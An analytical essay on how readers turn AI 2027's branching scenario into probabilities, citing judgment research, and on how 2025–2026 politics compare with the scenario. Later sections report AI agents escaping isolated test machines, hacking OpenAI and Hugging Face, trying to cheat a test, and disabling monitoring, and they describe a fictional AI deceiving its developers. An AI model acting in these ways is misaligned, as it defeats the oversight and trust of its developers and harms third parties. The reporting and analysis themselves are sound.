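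There may also be good outcomes without a slowdown. Alexander told Patel he wasn't completely convinced that we won't get something like "alignment by default", in which ordinary training produces AI with acceptable goals. In the invented example, AI doesn't slow down in 80 percent of cases. If even one in ten of those turned out well, they would add 8 percentage points, more than the 6 that come from slowing down. A slowdown would still triple the chance of a good outcome wherever it happened, but most good futures would come from races because races are much more common. AI 2027 pairs slowing down with survival and racing with extinction, so readers don't see a race that ends well or a slowdown that fails.

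## How do readers turn a branching story into a likelihood?

AI 2027 has two endings but no probabilities for them, so readers who come away thinking that a slowdown has a 10 or 50 percent chance have supplied the number themselves. Psychologists have studied how people make such estimates since the 1970s. Their subjects did a similar task with elections, floods and job applications instead of AI. They read about something that might happen, then judged how likely it was.

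### A cause makes an event more believable

In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Some of them estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The others estimated the chance that both this suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland would happen that year.

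An invasion plus a suspension can't be more likely than a suspension, because every future with both events also contains the suspension. Yet forecasters asked only about the suspension gave it an average chance of 0.14 percent, while those asked about both events together gave 0.47 percent. Tversky and Kahneman, who published the results in 1983, called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

Other questions produced smaller gaps. The forecasters put the chance of a 30 percent drop in American oil consumption at 0.22 percent, but at 0.36 percent when the question added a dramatic rise in oil prices. A sample of 245 students put the chance of a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America at 2.2 percent, and the chance of a California earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1 percent.

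Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. A diplomatic break would have been fairly likely if Russia had invaded Poland, and this raised people's estimates of the chance that both would happen. To test the importance of the causal link, they asked 115 students whether a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Fifty-eight percent wrongly chose the combination. When the question paired one man's heart attack with an unrelated man's age, only 29 percent made the mistake.

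AI 2027 connects its events by cause and effect. A committee's vote to slow down AI is easier to believe when it follows a leaked memo, a public backlash and a round of subpoenas, although each added step makes the whole sequence less likely.

Motives work in much the same way. Tversky and Kahneman told 171 students about a meek businessman under police investigation and asked them to rank what the police might find. For half the students, one possibility was that he had killed an employee, and 23 percent ranked this above his being a drug addict. For the other half, it was that he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police, and 50 percent ranked this above drug addiction. Because AI 2027 gives motives only for the slowdown vote, readers may find that vote easier to believe, even though the authors found racing more plausible. The effect may be small, since readers can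 easily guess why the committee would keep racing.

### How much of this is a mistake?

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that many such biases disappear when people are asked about frequencies instead of probabilities. *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins's review of the dispute, lists the conjunction fallacy as one of the three biases at the center of the disagreement. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found ways of asking that reduced the error, but mentioning percentages wasn't enough. When they asked 147 students what percentage of men in the survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65 percent of the students still gave the combination the higher figure.

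The Istanbul result also has a more charitable explanation. Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves. Perhaps the people who saw only the suspension couldn't think of a way it might happen and guessed too low, while the mention of Poland reminded the others of a real danger. This doesn't explain the heart attack question, where the students saw both statements side by side. But it matters for AI 2027, because someone who had never considered that a company's own AI might work against it has learned something from the story and is right to raise their estimate of that danger. They would be wrong, however, to think the danger is most likely to take the exact form that AI 2027 describes.

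Imagining an outcome may make it seem more likely even when people don't explain what would cause it. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine the result of the coming American presidential election. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Gerald Ford winning. Some students also had to explain the imagined result, but this made no further difference. A second experiment, in which 93 students imagined a good or bad season for the previous year's college football champions, had less clear results. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they didn't predict a better record.

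Carroll's students spent a few minutes imagining outcomes on request. A reader of AI 2027 chooses an ending at the fork and then spends much longer reading it. If Carroll's election finding also applies to these readers, people who read only the race ending will think extinction more likely than people who read only the slowdown ending, even if the two groups started with the same opinions.

Cascio (2011) observed in *The Foresight Paradox* that people accept a forecast more readily when it is certain and detailed, even though the detail makes it less likely to come true.

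### Branches that aren't on the page

A fault tree is a diagram engineers use to list what could go wrong with a system. A tree for a car that won't start might have branches for the battery, the fuel, the ignition and "everything else". If the designer deletes the fuel branch, a reader should add the chance of a fuel problem to "everything else".

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, found that people were "quite insensitive" to what a tree left out. People also judged a problem to be more important when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one. Adding detail within the tree had only small effects. This is some reassurance after the Istanbul study, although a more detailed diagram is different from a story with causes.

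AI 2027 has no branch for "everything else". A reader who behaves like these subjects will overlook outcomes such as a court order, an early treaty or a race that turns out well, and will divide most of the probability between the scenario's two endings.

Tversky and Kahneman noticed a related problem with scenarios. In a story, an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, seems more probable than an equally probable outcome that could happen in many ways, each of them unlikely, such as the failure of a careful plan. A political slowdown resembles the failed plan because it could happen by many routes, none of which is convincing by itself as the next step in the story.

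### The pull toward equal shares

Someone who knows nothing about ten candidates for a prize will probably give each a one in ten chance. Psychologists call this an ignorance prior. It is a reasonable starting point, but it depends on how many possibilities the person has in mind, and the way a question is worded can change that number even when the event is the same.

Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed in 2003 that the wording of a question can change how likely people think an event is. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, yes and no, while "Will the hottest day of the week be Sunday?" suggests seven. Both questions are about the same event, but people gave it a higher probability when the wording suggested two possibilities.

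Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, report five studies in which people assigned probabilities to a list of events. The answers were biased toward giving each listed event the same probability. Fox and Clemen suspected that people start from equal probabilities and don't adjust far enough toward what they believe. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even top experts in decision analysis showed it.

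A larger replication gives a better estimate of the effect's size. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the 2003 studies with 603 Americans recruited online. Each person saw either the two-way or the many-way wording throughout. The last column of the table, a rough calculation from the study's averages, shows how far people would have to lean toward equal shares to produce the gap between the two wordings.

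| Event | Average with two-way wording | Average with many-way wording | Implied lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the week's hottest day (7 options) | 32% | 27% | 15% |
| Michigan wins a seven-team lacrosse league | 28% | 25% | 8% |
| IBM rises most of the 30 Dow Jones stocks | 20% | 18% | 4% |
| A weather event covering 5 of 7 options | 57% | 67% | 47% |
| An applicant gets a job (10 options) | 60% | 48% | 31% |

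In the fourth row, equal shares would give five sevenths. That is more than a half, so the many-way wording should raise the estimate, and it did. Ding and Feldman counted the replication as mostly successful, but most effects were smaller than in 2003, and the stock question showed no reliable difference.

The effect on people's choices also failed to replicate. In the original experiment, participants chose between a safer payment and a riskier one that depended on an uncertain event. With the two-way wording, 23 percent chose the riskier payment, compared with 11 percent with the many-way wording. In the replication, the figures were 21 and 24 percent, a small difference in the opposite direction. So a branching story might change the probability a reader gives in conversation without changing what the reader does about AI.

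The drift persists when people give a range instead of a single probability. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people gave a lower and an upper probability, and the drift appeared in both.

### From 10 percent to 26 percent

The simplest description of the drift is a weighted average. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a model of this kind, which mixes a person's real support for an event with a prior belief about the options. If the prior gives every option an equal share, the formula is:

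stated probability = (1 − w) × belief + w × (1/n)

Here n is the number of branches and w is how far the reader leans toward equal shares, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

Suppose a reader believes, based on everything she knows, that a slowdown has a 10 percent chance, but when she estimates its likelihood she gives that belief 60 percent of the weight and an equal split among the story's endings the other 40 percent. If the story has two endings, the equal share is 50 percent, so she says 26 percent (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50). If it has four, the equal share is 25 percent, so she says 16 percent (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 25), even though her evidence about governments is the same.

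A lean of 40 percent is near the top of the range in the replication. With a lean of 15 percent, as in the question about Sunday, the same reader would say 16 percent with two endings and 12 percent with four. The true lean might be larger than the table shows, because the wording didn't fully control how people thought. About a third of those who saw the two-way question about Sunday still gave an answer close to one seventh.

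Readers' estimates are probably closer to equal odds for political branches than for most subjects. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* proposes that people estimate a probability by calling examples to mind, starting from the assumption that all the options are equally likely. The fewer examples they have, the more that assumption affects the estimate. Most people can recall many hot Sundays, but they have no memory of a vote like the one in AI 2027.

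Under the formula, the reader's estimate also depends partly on which ending the authors split. Suppose the slowdown ending came in two versions, one with a treaty and one without, and the race ending stayed whole. Two of the three stories would then be slowdowns, and the reader with the 40 percent lean would put the total chance of a slowdown at about 33 percent. If the authors split the race ending instead, she would put it at 19 percent. Fischhoff and his colleagues saw the same effect when they divided a branch of the fault tree.

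Some readers will deliberately treat each branch as equally likely. Some in business planning have long argued that scenarios describe possible futures, not likely ones, and that managers should treat them all as equally likely and prepare for each. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, sets out this argument and then the case against it. The advice makes sense for a manager who wants a plan for every scenario, but it is no reason to think that AI 2027's committee is as likely to slow down as to race.

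### When the total passes 100 percent

The equal-shares experiments mostly concern people who divide one total among several options. People who think hard about each option separately can instead assign too much probability to every one.

Philip Tetlock, a political psychologist who measured experts' accuracy for two decades, had some of them work through scenarios about the breakup of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. According to Econlib's (2006) account of his 2005 book, their probabilities added up to about 100 percent before the exercise. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada's possible futures added up to 158 percent. Each specific path, such as one that began with Quebec seceding, had become easier to imagine and therefore seemed more likely, but the experts hadn't lowered the probabilities of the alternatives. If that total were scaled back to 100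 percent, an outcome rated at 50 percent would fall to about 32 percent.

According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, imagining a scenario raised its apparent likelihood more for experts than for educated amateurs, and more detail made the effect worse. The experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and criticize their own views, were more susceptible than the hedgehogs, who explain everything with one big idea, even though foxes are normally the better forecasters. When Tetlock pointed out the inconsistency in their estimates, hedgehogs tended to return to their original numbers, while foxes moved toward the ones they had reached during the exercise. There was limited evidence that the exercises made forecasts less accurate, especially those of the foxes.

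Readers of AI 2027 make one of two mistakes, depending on how they read it. Those who look at the fork and ask which way the vote will go are dividing 100 percent between two options, and will drift toward 50 percent for each. If they instead read each ending through and judge it separately, they might find the race 70 percent convincing and the slowdown 50 percent convincing, without noticing that the total is 120 percent.

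Tetlock also found that imagining a change inflated its probability more than imagining that things would stay the same. The world is transformed in both endings of AI 2027. There is no ending in which AI research gets harder in 2027 and the committee never needs to meet, so readers aren't prompted to imagine this least dramatic future and raise their estimate of its probability.

### A prediction, a warning or a choice

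In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Jasmine Sun asked Kokotajlo about the biggest misunderstanding of AI 2027's format. He said people sometimes think the team is more confident than it is and read the scenario as a statement of what will happen instead of a best guess, though most people don't seem to make this mistake. His impression comes from conversations, and people who discuss a forecast with its author have probably read it more carefully than most.

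The team publicly corrected readers who took the year of AGI's arrival too literally. On November 22, 2025, seven months after publication, it added a note to AI 2027 about its median dates for AGI "to prevent misunderstandings". The note doesn't mention the odds of either ending, so it doesn't correct readers who took the fork as a coin toss.

An endorsement on the site's front page suggests that AI 2027 is both a forecast and an exploration. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio calls it a "scenario-type prediction", then says that nobody has a crystal ball and that such writing can help people notice important questions.

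News reports have tended to mention only one of AI 2027's endings. Semafor, writing about AI 2040 in 2026, described AI 2027 as a "gloomy prediction" of what happens if AI progress continues unchecked: "Humanity doesn't make it." This is a fair summary of the race ending, and it includes the condition, but it omits the ending in which humanity survives. Semafor also treated AI 2027 as a warning, citing it as a clear case of the AI safety movement using fear as a motivator. Axios similarly called it a report "predicting dire outcomes".

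People who know the field well don't seem to give the two endings equal weight. The blogger Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, treats the race as the default that the authors expect and the slowdown as "more like a hail mary pass", written to show that a good outcome is possible in theory. This reading is close to the authors' account of how they wrote the endings. It also fits Fox and Clemen's finding that knowledge of a subject weakens the tendency to give each option the same probability, although one well-informed blogger's view is very weak evidence for that finding.

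Others read the fork as a choice they could help make. One commenter in an online discussion accepted the story's premises and asked what an ordinary person should do. The commenter's ideas included buying Nvidia shares, publicizing AI 2027 so that political leaders would push for the slowdown, and moving to the United States because it plays a decisive role in both endings. The case for moving depends on the two endings covering most of what could happen, and it would be much weaker in a future where China takes the lead.

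AI 2040 drew a different reaction from Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whom Zvi quotes. Hobbhahn said his first thought was that too many improbable things had to go right. He took this to mean the plan was "unrealistic", when he should have concluded that the problem is very hard and that this was the best plan available. So a long chain of events can also make a reader more doubtful, which is the opposite of what happened in Istanbul. Perhaps readers multiply the probabilities of the steps when deciding whether to support a plan, but forget to when they are only picturing an outcome.

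Readers may also judge political steps more harshly than technical ones. Kyle Corbitt, whom Zvi also quotes, found AI 2040's technology roughly plausible but its politics naive, because he couldn't see Canadian voters letting China build thousands of datacenters. People have less experience to check a technical claim against, since most have watched voters reject things but few have seen research speed up twentyfold.

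### Objections to the form, and Kokotajlo's replies

Several critics think the trouble lies with scenario forecasting itself. Sun summarized three of their arguments and put some of them to Kokotajlo.

Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang argue that AI 2027 obscures the places where people could change the outcome and uses its authors' credentials to make doom seem inevitable. The story's structure gives their argument some support, because it marks only one decision as a fork and presents others, such as the President's refusal to negotiate with China, as ordinary events.

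Forecasters' credentials may also make a branch seem more likely to readers. AI 2027's foreword mentions Kokotajlo's successful earlier predictions and Lifland's first place on a forecasting leaderboard. These are good reasons to take the forecasts seriously, but they are weak evidence about the scenario's vote, which no forecast produced. LeCompte reports Tetlock's view that the public mostly doesn't check forecasters' records and relies on simple signs of quality, such as fame, affiliation and the amount of detail in a scenario. Those signs may even be associated with lower accuracy.

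Kokotajlo didn't answer Dai and Huang by name, but he explained why he thinks a frightening story can give people more control over events. He hopes that the more people think about where AI is heading, the more they will notice the dangers and avoid them. Keeping quiet, he said, would be like seeing a bus head for a cliff and telling the passengers not to mention it in case the driver accelerates. This is a good reason to publish, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the story shows people so few places to intervene. That limitation is partly why AI 2040, with its five plans, is more useful to someone who wants to act.

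Ben Recht objects that forecasts mix empirical research with advocacy, because people always frame scenarios and expert surveys to advance their own goals. Kokotajlo told Sun that he tried to avoid this. He thinks most fiction is dangerous to learn from because it is written to entertain or to prove a point, whereas AI 2027 was the team's best guess, written without a particular lesson in mind.

His defense works better for the race ending than for the slowdown ending, where the writers decided in advance that humans would stay in control. It also applies better to the scenario's content than to its style. Kokotajlo said Alexander's rewriting made the scenario more entertaining but left the events the same. Carroll's students thought an outcome more likely just from picturing it, so a livelier version of the same events could be more persuasive without adding evidence.

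The blogger titotal found errors in the team's model and argued that, given these errors, AI 2027 had created a dangerous illusion of certainty. Sun raised a similar objection to long scenarios in general, that the early steps sound reasonable, but by 2027 the reader is following a very improbable path. Kokotajlo agreed that the probability of "literally this scenario" is extremely small. He still expected the story to broadly resemble what actually happens, and thought people could learn from it for that reason.

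That reply leaves open whether the political branch, a vote in October 2027, is a detail or part of the outline. A reader who accepts that the details are unlikely but the outline is about right still has to decide, because two futures can have broadly similar technology and opposite votes.

Kokotajlo was more worried about companies than about ordinary readers. He expects AI companies to show AI 2027 to investors and to cite it as a reason to cut corners on safety, arguing that China or a less careful competitor will race anyway. That argument works only if people read the race ending as a forecast of what everyone else will do. Kokotajlo argues that the companies would find another justification if AI 2027 didn't exist, and that the benefits of publishing are worth it, but he said the problem keeps him up at night a bit.

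Sun doubted many of the predictions but liked the format. She pointed out that anyone who puts dates on a forecast risks being publicly wrong, and she wished the site had a live display of new evidence and how it changed the authors' minds. She suspected that much of the dispute comes down to values, since some people welcome more ideas, including wrong ones, while others want only carefully checked work to get attention.

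Richard Ngo, who helped critique AI 2040 before its release, wanted its dates removed because people would fixate on 2040 and miss the details. Zvi disagreed, arguing that a story like this needs dates and that critics would have mocked it for leaving them out. The correction on AI 2027's front page suggests Ngo was right that people would fixate on the year, though readers couldn't have checked the forecast without dates.

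### Would more branches help?

Kokotajlo's main remedy for false certainty is more scenarios. He told Sun that people won't have the illusion if they have "an actual tree structure" in front of them. At the time of the interview, the team was working on two more branches, both splitting off before October 2027, which would have given AI 2027 four endings. The team had also run a contest for outside scenarios, but only about 15 people entered and most of the entries were poor. In one entry, the Pope gives a speech and the world moves to global governance. Kokotajlo marked it down for implausibility but noted that Vance had said he wanted the Pope to get more involved in AI.

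The equal-shares experiments support his hope in one respect. More branches mean a smaller equal share for each, so readers should become less confident in any one of them. The reader who believed in a 10 percent chance of a slowdown and said 26 percent with two endings came much closer to her real view with four. But the drift toward equal shares also lowers confidence that is justified. A reader with good reason to give the race ending 70 percent, who also leans 40 percent of the way to equal shares, would say 62 percent with two endings and 52 percent with four, which is further from what his evidence supports. Tetlock's results are less encouraging still, because people who worked through more possibilities ended up judging all of them too likely.

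The most direct test is a business forecasting experiment in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019). In it, 68 business students saw graphs of weekly demand for six phones and tablets. They forecast the next week's demand and said how confident they were that the real figure would fall within 5 percent of their forecast. One group had only the graphs. Two other groups also got an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, mild in one group and strong in the other.

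Demand varied randomly around 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. Students without scenarios missed it by 17 units on average, compared with 24 for those with mild scenarios and 23 for those with strong ones. The scenarios also didn't significantly reduce overconfidence. In every group, the students' confidence implied that demand typically differed from the average by only 5 or 6 units, when the true figure was 12.5 for some products and 25 for others.

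Goodwin and colleagues think the students paid attention to whichever scenario matched the latest point on the graph and discounted the other. After a good week, the optimistic story seemed to confirm a rise that was just noise. Readers of AI 2027 could do something similar with the news. A month of talk about regulation would make the slowdown ending look prescient, and a big model release would do the same for the race ending, even if neither event was much evidence of what a committee would do in a crisis.

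Forecasting demand for phones is very different from forecasting the fate of humanity, and the students' scenarios were deliberately short. In earlier experiments that Goodwin and colleagues reviewed, scenarios reduced overconfidence in some settings and increased it in others. Goodwin and Wright (2025), in *Can Narrative‐Based Scenarios Support Quantitative Judgmental Forecasting?*, also found little evidence that scenarios reduce bias, but suggested that the abbreviated scenarios used in experiments might be the reason. They thought scenarios could make forecasts more acceptable by giving people a clear rationale for them, but that is a drawback if the forecast is poor.

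Training has a better record. Collins's *Better forecasting* describes a large forecasting tournament in which some participants received less than an hour of instruction a year in developing scenarios. They practiced questioning their assumptions, considering best and worst cases, and making sure that the probabilities of all the options added up to 100 percent. Another group learned probabilistic reasoning instead. Collins calls the training a rare exception to the general finding that teaching people about their biases does little for their decisions. Requiring probabilities to add up to 100 percent guards against the mistake that Tetlock's experts made. A reader could quickly apply this rule to AI 2027 by assigning one probability to each of its two endings and one to everything else.

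More branches also can't help people who never see them. Zvi expected that most people who encounter AI 2040 won't read it and will reduce it to a few sentences. He listed five points he thought those summaries would keep, including slowing down and making a deal with China, but none was about the alternative plans. Semafor and Axios had already reported only one of AI 2027's two endings.

Kokotajlo has tried a format that avoids some of these problems. In his scenario workshops, each person spends three hours writing down how they think the future will go. At one workshop, the organizers taped the stories to a wall in order of how fast events moved, and people walked along it and compared them. Each story was a different person's best guess, so if 15 out of 20 writers had the government step in, that would at least show what those 20 people expected. Counting the two endings of AI 2027 doesn't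 work the same way, because the same few people wrote both.

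## How do the imagined political events compare with those of 2025 and 2026?

AI 2027 came out in April 2025, so by early December 2026 it could be compared with twenty months of real politics. Its biggest political events are set in October 2027, which is still ahead. Its chapter on late 2026 has very little politics. 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington, and the Defense Department quietly starts paying OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research. Real governments reacted earlier than the governments in that chapter, but they did much less than the fictional ones do in October 2027, partly because they had less to react to.

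| Kind of event | In AI 2027 | Nearest real event by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of alarming AI behavior | A whistleblower leaks a safety memo, October 2027 | OpenAI announces that its AI agents hacked another company, July 2026 |
| Public opinion | 20% of Americans name AI as the top problem | 1% name computers or technology; Gallup has no separate line for AI |
| Legislative action | Congress issues subpoenas, but there is no meaningful regulation | Three state safety laws; letters and three unpassed proposals in Congress |
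| Government control of a company | Officials join the committee that oversees OpenBrain | California asks a court to change how OpenAI operates |
| A company's own slowdown | In one ending, the committee votes to stop relying on Agent-4 | Anthropic delays training its next model by at least six weeks |
| US–China talks | No slowdown deal in 2027; AI-designed deals in 2028 or 2029 | No pause or mutual slowdown |

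### A break-in instead of a memo

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. Each AI agent, a copy of a model working through one task, was supposed to stay on its own isolated computer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that agents got online anyway, shared discoveries on an improvised message board and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. They also broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website lets people share AI models. An unreleased OpenAI research model was mainly responsible.

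METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a contractor for Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, is also an author of AI 2040. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that about 1,200 agents used the message board. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on the whole test, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. This was pointless because OpenAI's scoring system didn't include the check they were trying to pass.

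These agents were only trying to pass a test, whereas Agent-4 deceives OpenBrain so that it can give its successor its own goals. They also broke out, which AI 2027 says a misaligned AI probably wouldn't do. The scenario could still be right about a system with a long-term plan to protect. But unlike in the scenario, governments may get practice from seeing several clumsy failures before they face a careful schemer.

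The news also came out differently, through the companies' own announcements rather than a leak. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, its staff made the connection the next day, and the company went public on July 21. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes the statement that chief executive Sam Altman posted on social media.

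That is weaker evidence of openness than it looks, because the victim was another company and had already spoken about it. In the fictional case, nobody outside OpenBrain is harmed, so OpenBrain can keep quiet. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) provides a closer comparison. According to California's complaint, OpenAI itself reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, which is much like the contents of the fictional memo.

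According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the same complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27 of them. If that is accurate, a whistleblower could still have leaked more than 50 incidents. The record weakens AI 2027's assumption that the public would learn of such behavior only through a leak, but it doesn't show that companies disclose everything.

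### Carrying on, then stopping

An internal OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, about eight weeks before the announcement. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know what the message board was or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarized OpenAI's technical report as an admission that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

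In AI 2027, the warning reaches OpenBrain's leaders without trouble. In the real case, one team noticed something, but the people making decisions didn't hear about it or didn't understand it. Estimates of the chance of a vote should therefore account for the possibility that the evidence never reaches the committee.

OpenAI's response in early July resembles the race ending. After agents overloaded an internal server, the security team blocked one route they had used, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server. This happened to erase the agents' message board. Testing resumed, and by July 8 the agents had built another board. In the race ending, quick fixes also remove the warning signs and leave the cause in place. But OpenBrain's committee knows about the accusation and votes to continue anyway, whereas OpenAI's leaders didn't yet understand what they had found.

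OpenAI's response after July 19 looks more like the slowdown ending, in which the leading company shelves a suspect AI system. OpenAI stopped the tests and delayed its most advanced training runs. It also quarantined the research model within days, without a government order.

That decision was much easier than OpenBrain's because OpenAI had records of an actual break-in and was giving up one experimental model among several. The fictional committee has ambiguous test results, and OpenBrain depends on Agent-4 for almost all its research and for its cybersecurity. The July response supports the idea that companies will stop using a model after a clear failure, but it is much weaker evidence of what a company would do if it had to give up its best AI researcher on a suspicion.

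OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost its position because of the pause either. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newest public model roughly tied with Anthropic's for the highest capability score.

### From 1 percent to 20 percent

The scenario's 20 percent refers to Gallup's monthly poll on the country's most important problem. The poll's *Most Important Problem* table for autumn 2026 has no line for AI. The nearest category, advances in computers and technology, stood at 1 percent, compared with 26 percent for the government and poor leadership. Gallup took these readings after OpenAI had said publicly that its agents had hacked another company.

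The question probably understates concern about AI. It is open-ended (Gallup, 2026), so someone who is afraid of losing a job to AI might well answer "jobs" or "the economy". People can also dislike or fear AI without ranking it above everything else. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that 27 percent of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up from 20 percent a year earlier.

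In AI 2027, though, 20 percent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The AI Futures Project had forecast only 4 percent for 2027 without a leak, which is compatible with the 1 percent polled in 2026. The Hugging Face incident is the best available test of whether one newspaper article could add the rest, and it had little visible effect on the poll. But it also affected few people directly. Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The fictional article adds biological weapons and the automation of most office jobs, which would frighten far more people. The record is evidence against the idea that news of a rogue AI alone would produce a mass backlash, but it doesn't test the combination that AI 2027 describes.

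Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections. Candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, data centers' effect on utility bills and children's use of chatbots, but Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. The newsletter Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI hadn't decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also noted that the AI industry's campaign groups did badly while groups favoring safety rules did well. A politician might learn more from the campaign groups' results than from the Gallup figure, since a small number of motivated voters and donors can matter a lot on an issue that most people rank low.

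### The regulation that wasn't supposed to exist

The clearest miss is the assumption that there would be no meaningful regulation. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 but signed a milder bill, SB 53, a year later, and it has been in force since January 2026. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

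Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, after both the vote in AI 2027 and the arrival of superintelligence in its race ending.

AI 2027 mentions state law only in passing, as something the White House could override as a favor to OpenBrain. Politicians in Washington did try to override state AI rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ban on enforcing them, and that December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court. The three laws nonetheless survived into December 2026.

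None of the three laws would have made OpenBrain stop using Agent-4 in the fictional October, but SB 53 might have required the company to report it. The law's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Agent-4's behavior roughly fits that definition. OpenBrain's lawyers could argue that a few odd test results don't prove deception, and under that reading the company would have nothing to report until it was sure. If they took a more cautious view, California officials would know about Agent-4 within 15 days, perhaps before any newspaper did.

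This matters for the branch point because it gives the government another way to learn of the problem. The invented numbers used earlier for the steps leading to the vote included a 60 percent chance that the memo would leak. Mandatory reports and whistleblower protections should make it more likely than that that some official hears of the problem, although the official might work for California's state government in Sacramento rather than the White House.

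### Was Congress too slow?

AI 2027 dismisses Congress as too slow, too divided and too far out of the loop. The events of 2026 partly test each of these reasons.

Congress soon got involved. By August 10 House Democrats had sent OpenAI 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, noted that this approach was weak because only the Republican Speaker could arrange the sworn testimony the Democrats also wanted from AI executives. In September the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened his own investigation, Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. Answers to his 16 questions were due on October 1. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, Hawley thought it reckless that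 testing had continued after OpenAI detected the behavior. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026) described the separate inquiries as a sign of growing concern in Washington that AI could escape human control.

So the division between the parties was milder than AI 2027 predicted, at least when it came to asking questions. These lawmakers sent letters, whereas Congress in the story issues subpoenas, which people must obey. That could change in January 2027, when Democrats take over the committees. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects hearings and subpoenas. AI 2027's chapter on late 2026 doesn't mention the midterms, but their result makes the story's October 2027 subpoenas more plausible, and real ones could easily come months sooner.

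The criticism that government acts too slowly matches events best. By December 4, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), members of Congress had introduced three major proposals on advanced AI, but none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate AI systems and block dangerous ones.

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
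- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A rule about releases wouldn't obviously reach Agent-4, which OpenBrain uses only internally.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of it would take 18 months to start.

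If the SAFE AI Act became law as early as January 1, 2027, most of its measures would not take effect until July 2028, three months after superintelligence arrives even in the slowdown ending. If AI development takes several years longer than in the scenario, the act could be in force well before any company has a system like Agent-4.

### Judges and regulators instead of a committee

Nothing in these laws or proposals resembles the Oversight Committee, where officials and executives decide together whether to keep using a particular AI. The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act come closest, since they would at least be on site. The strongest government action against OpenAI was a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed on November 16.

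In its complaint, California argues that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its practices are a public nuisance, which in law means interfering with rights a whole community shares. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reported Bonta's view that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singled out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

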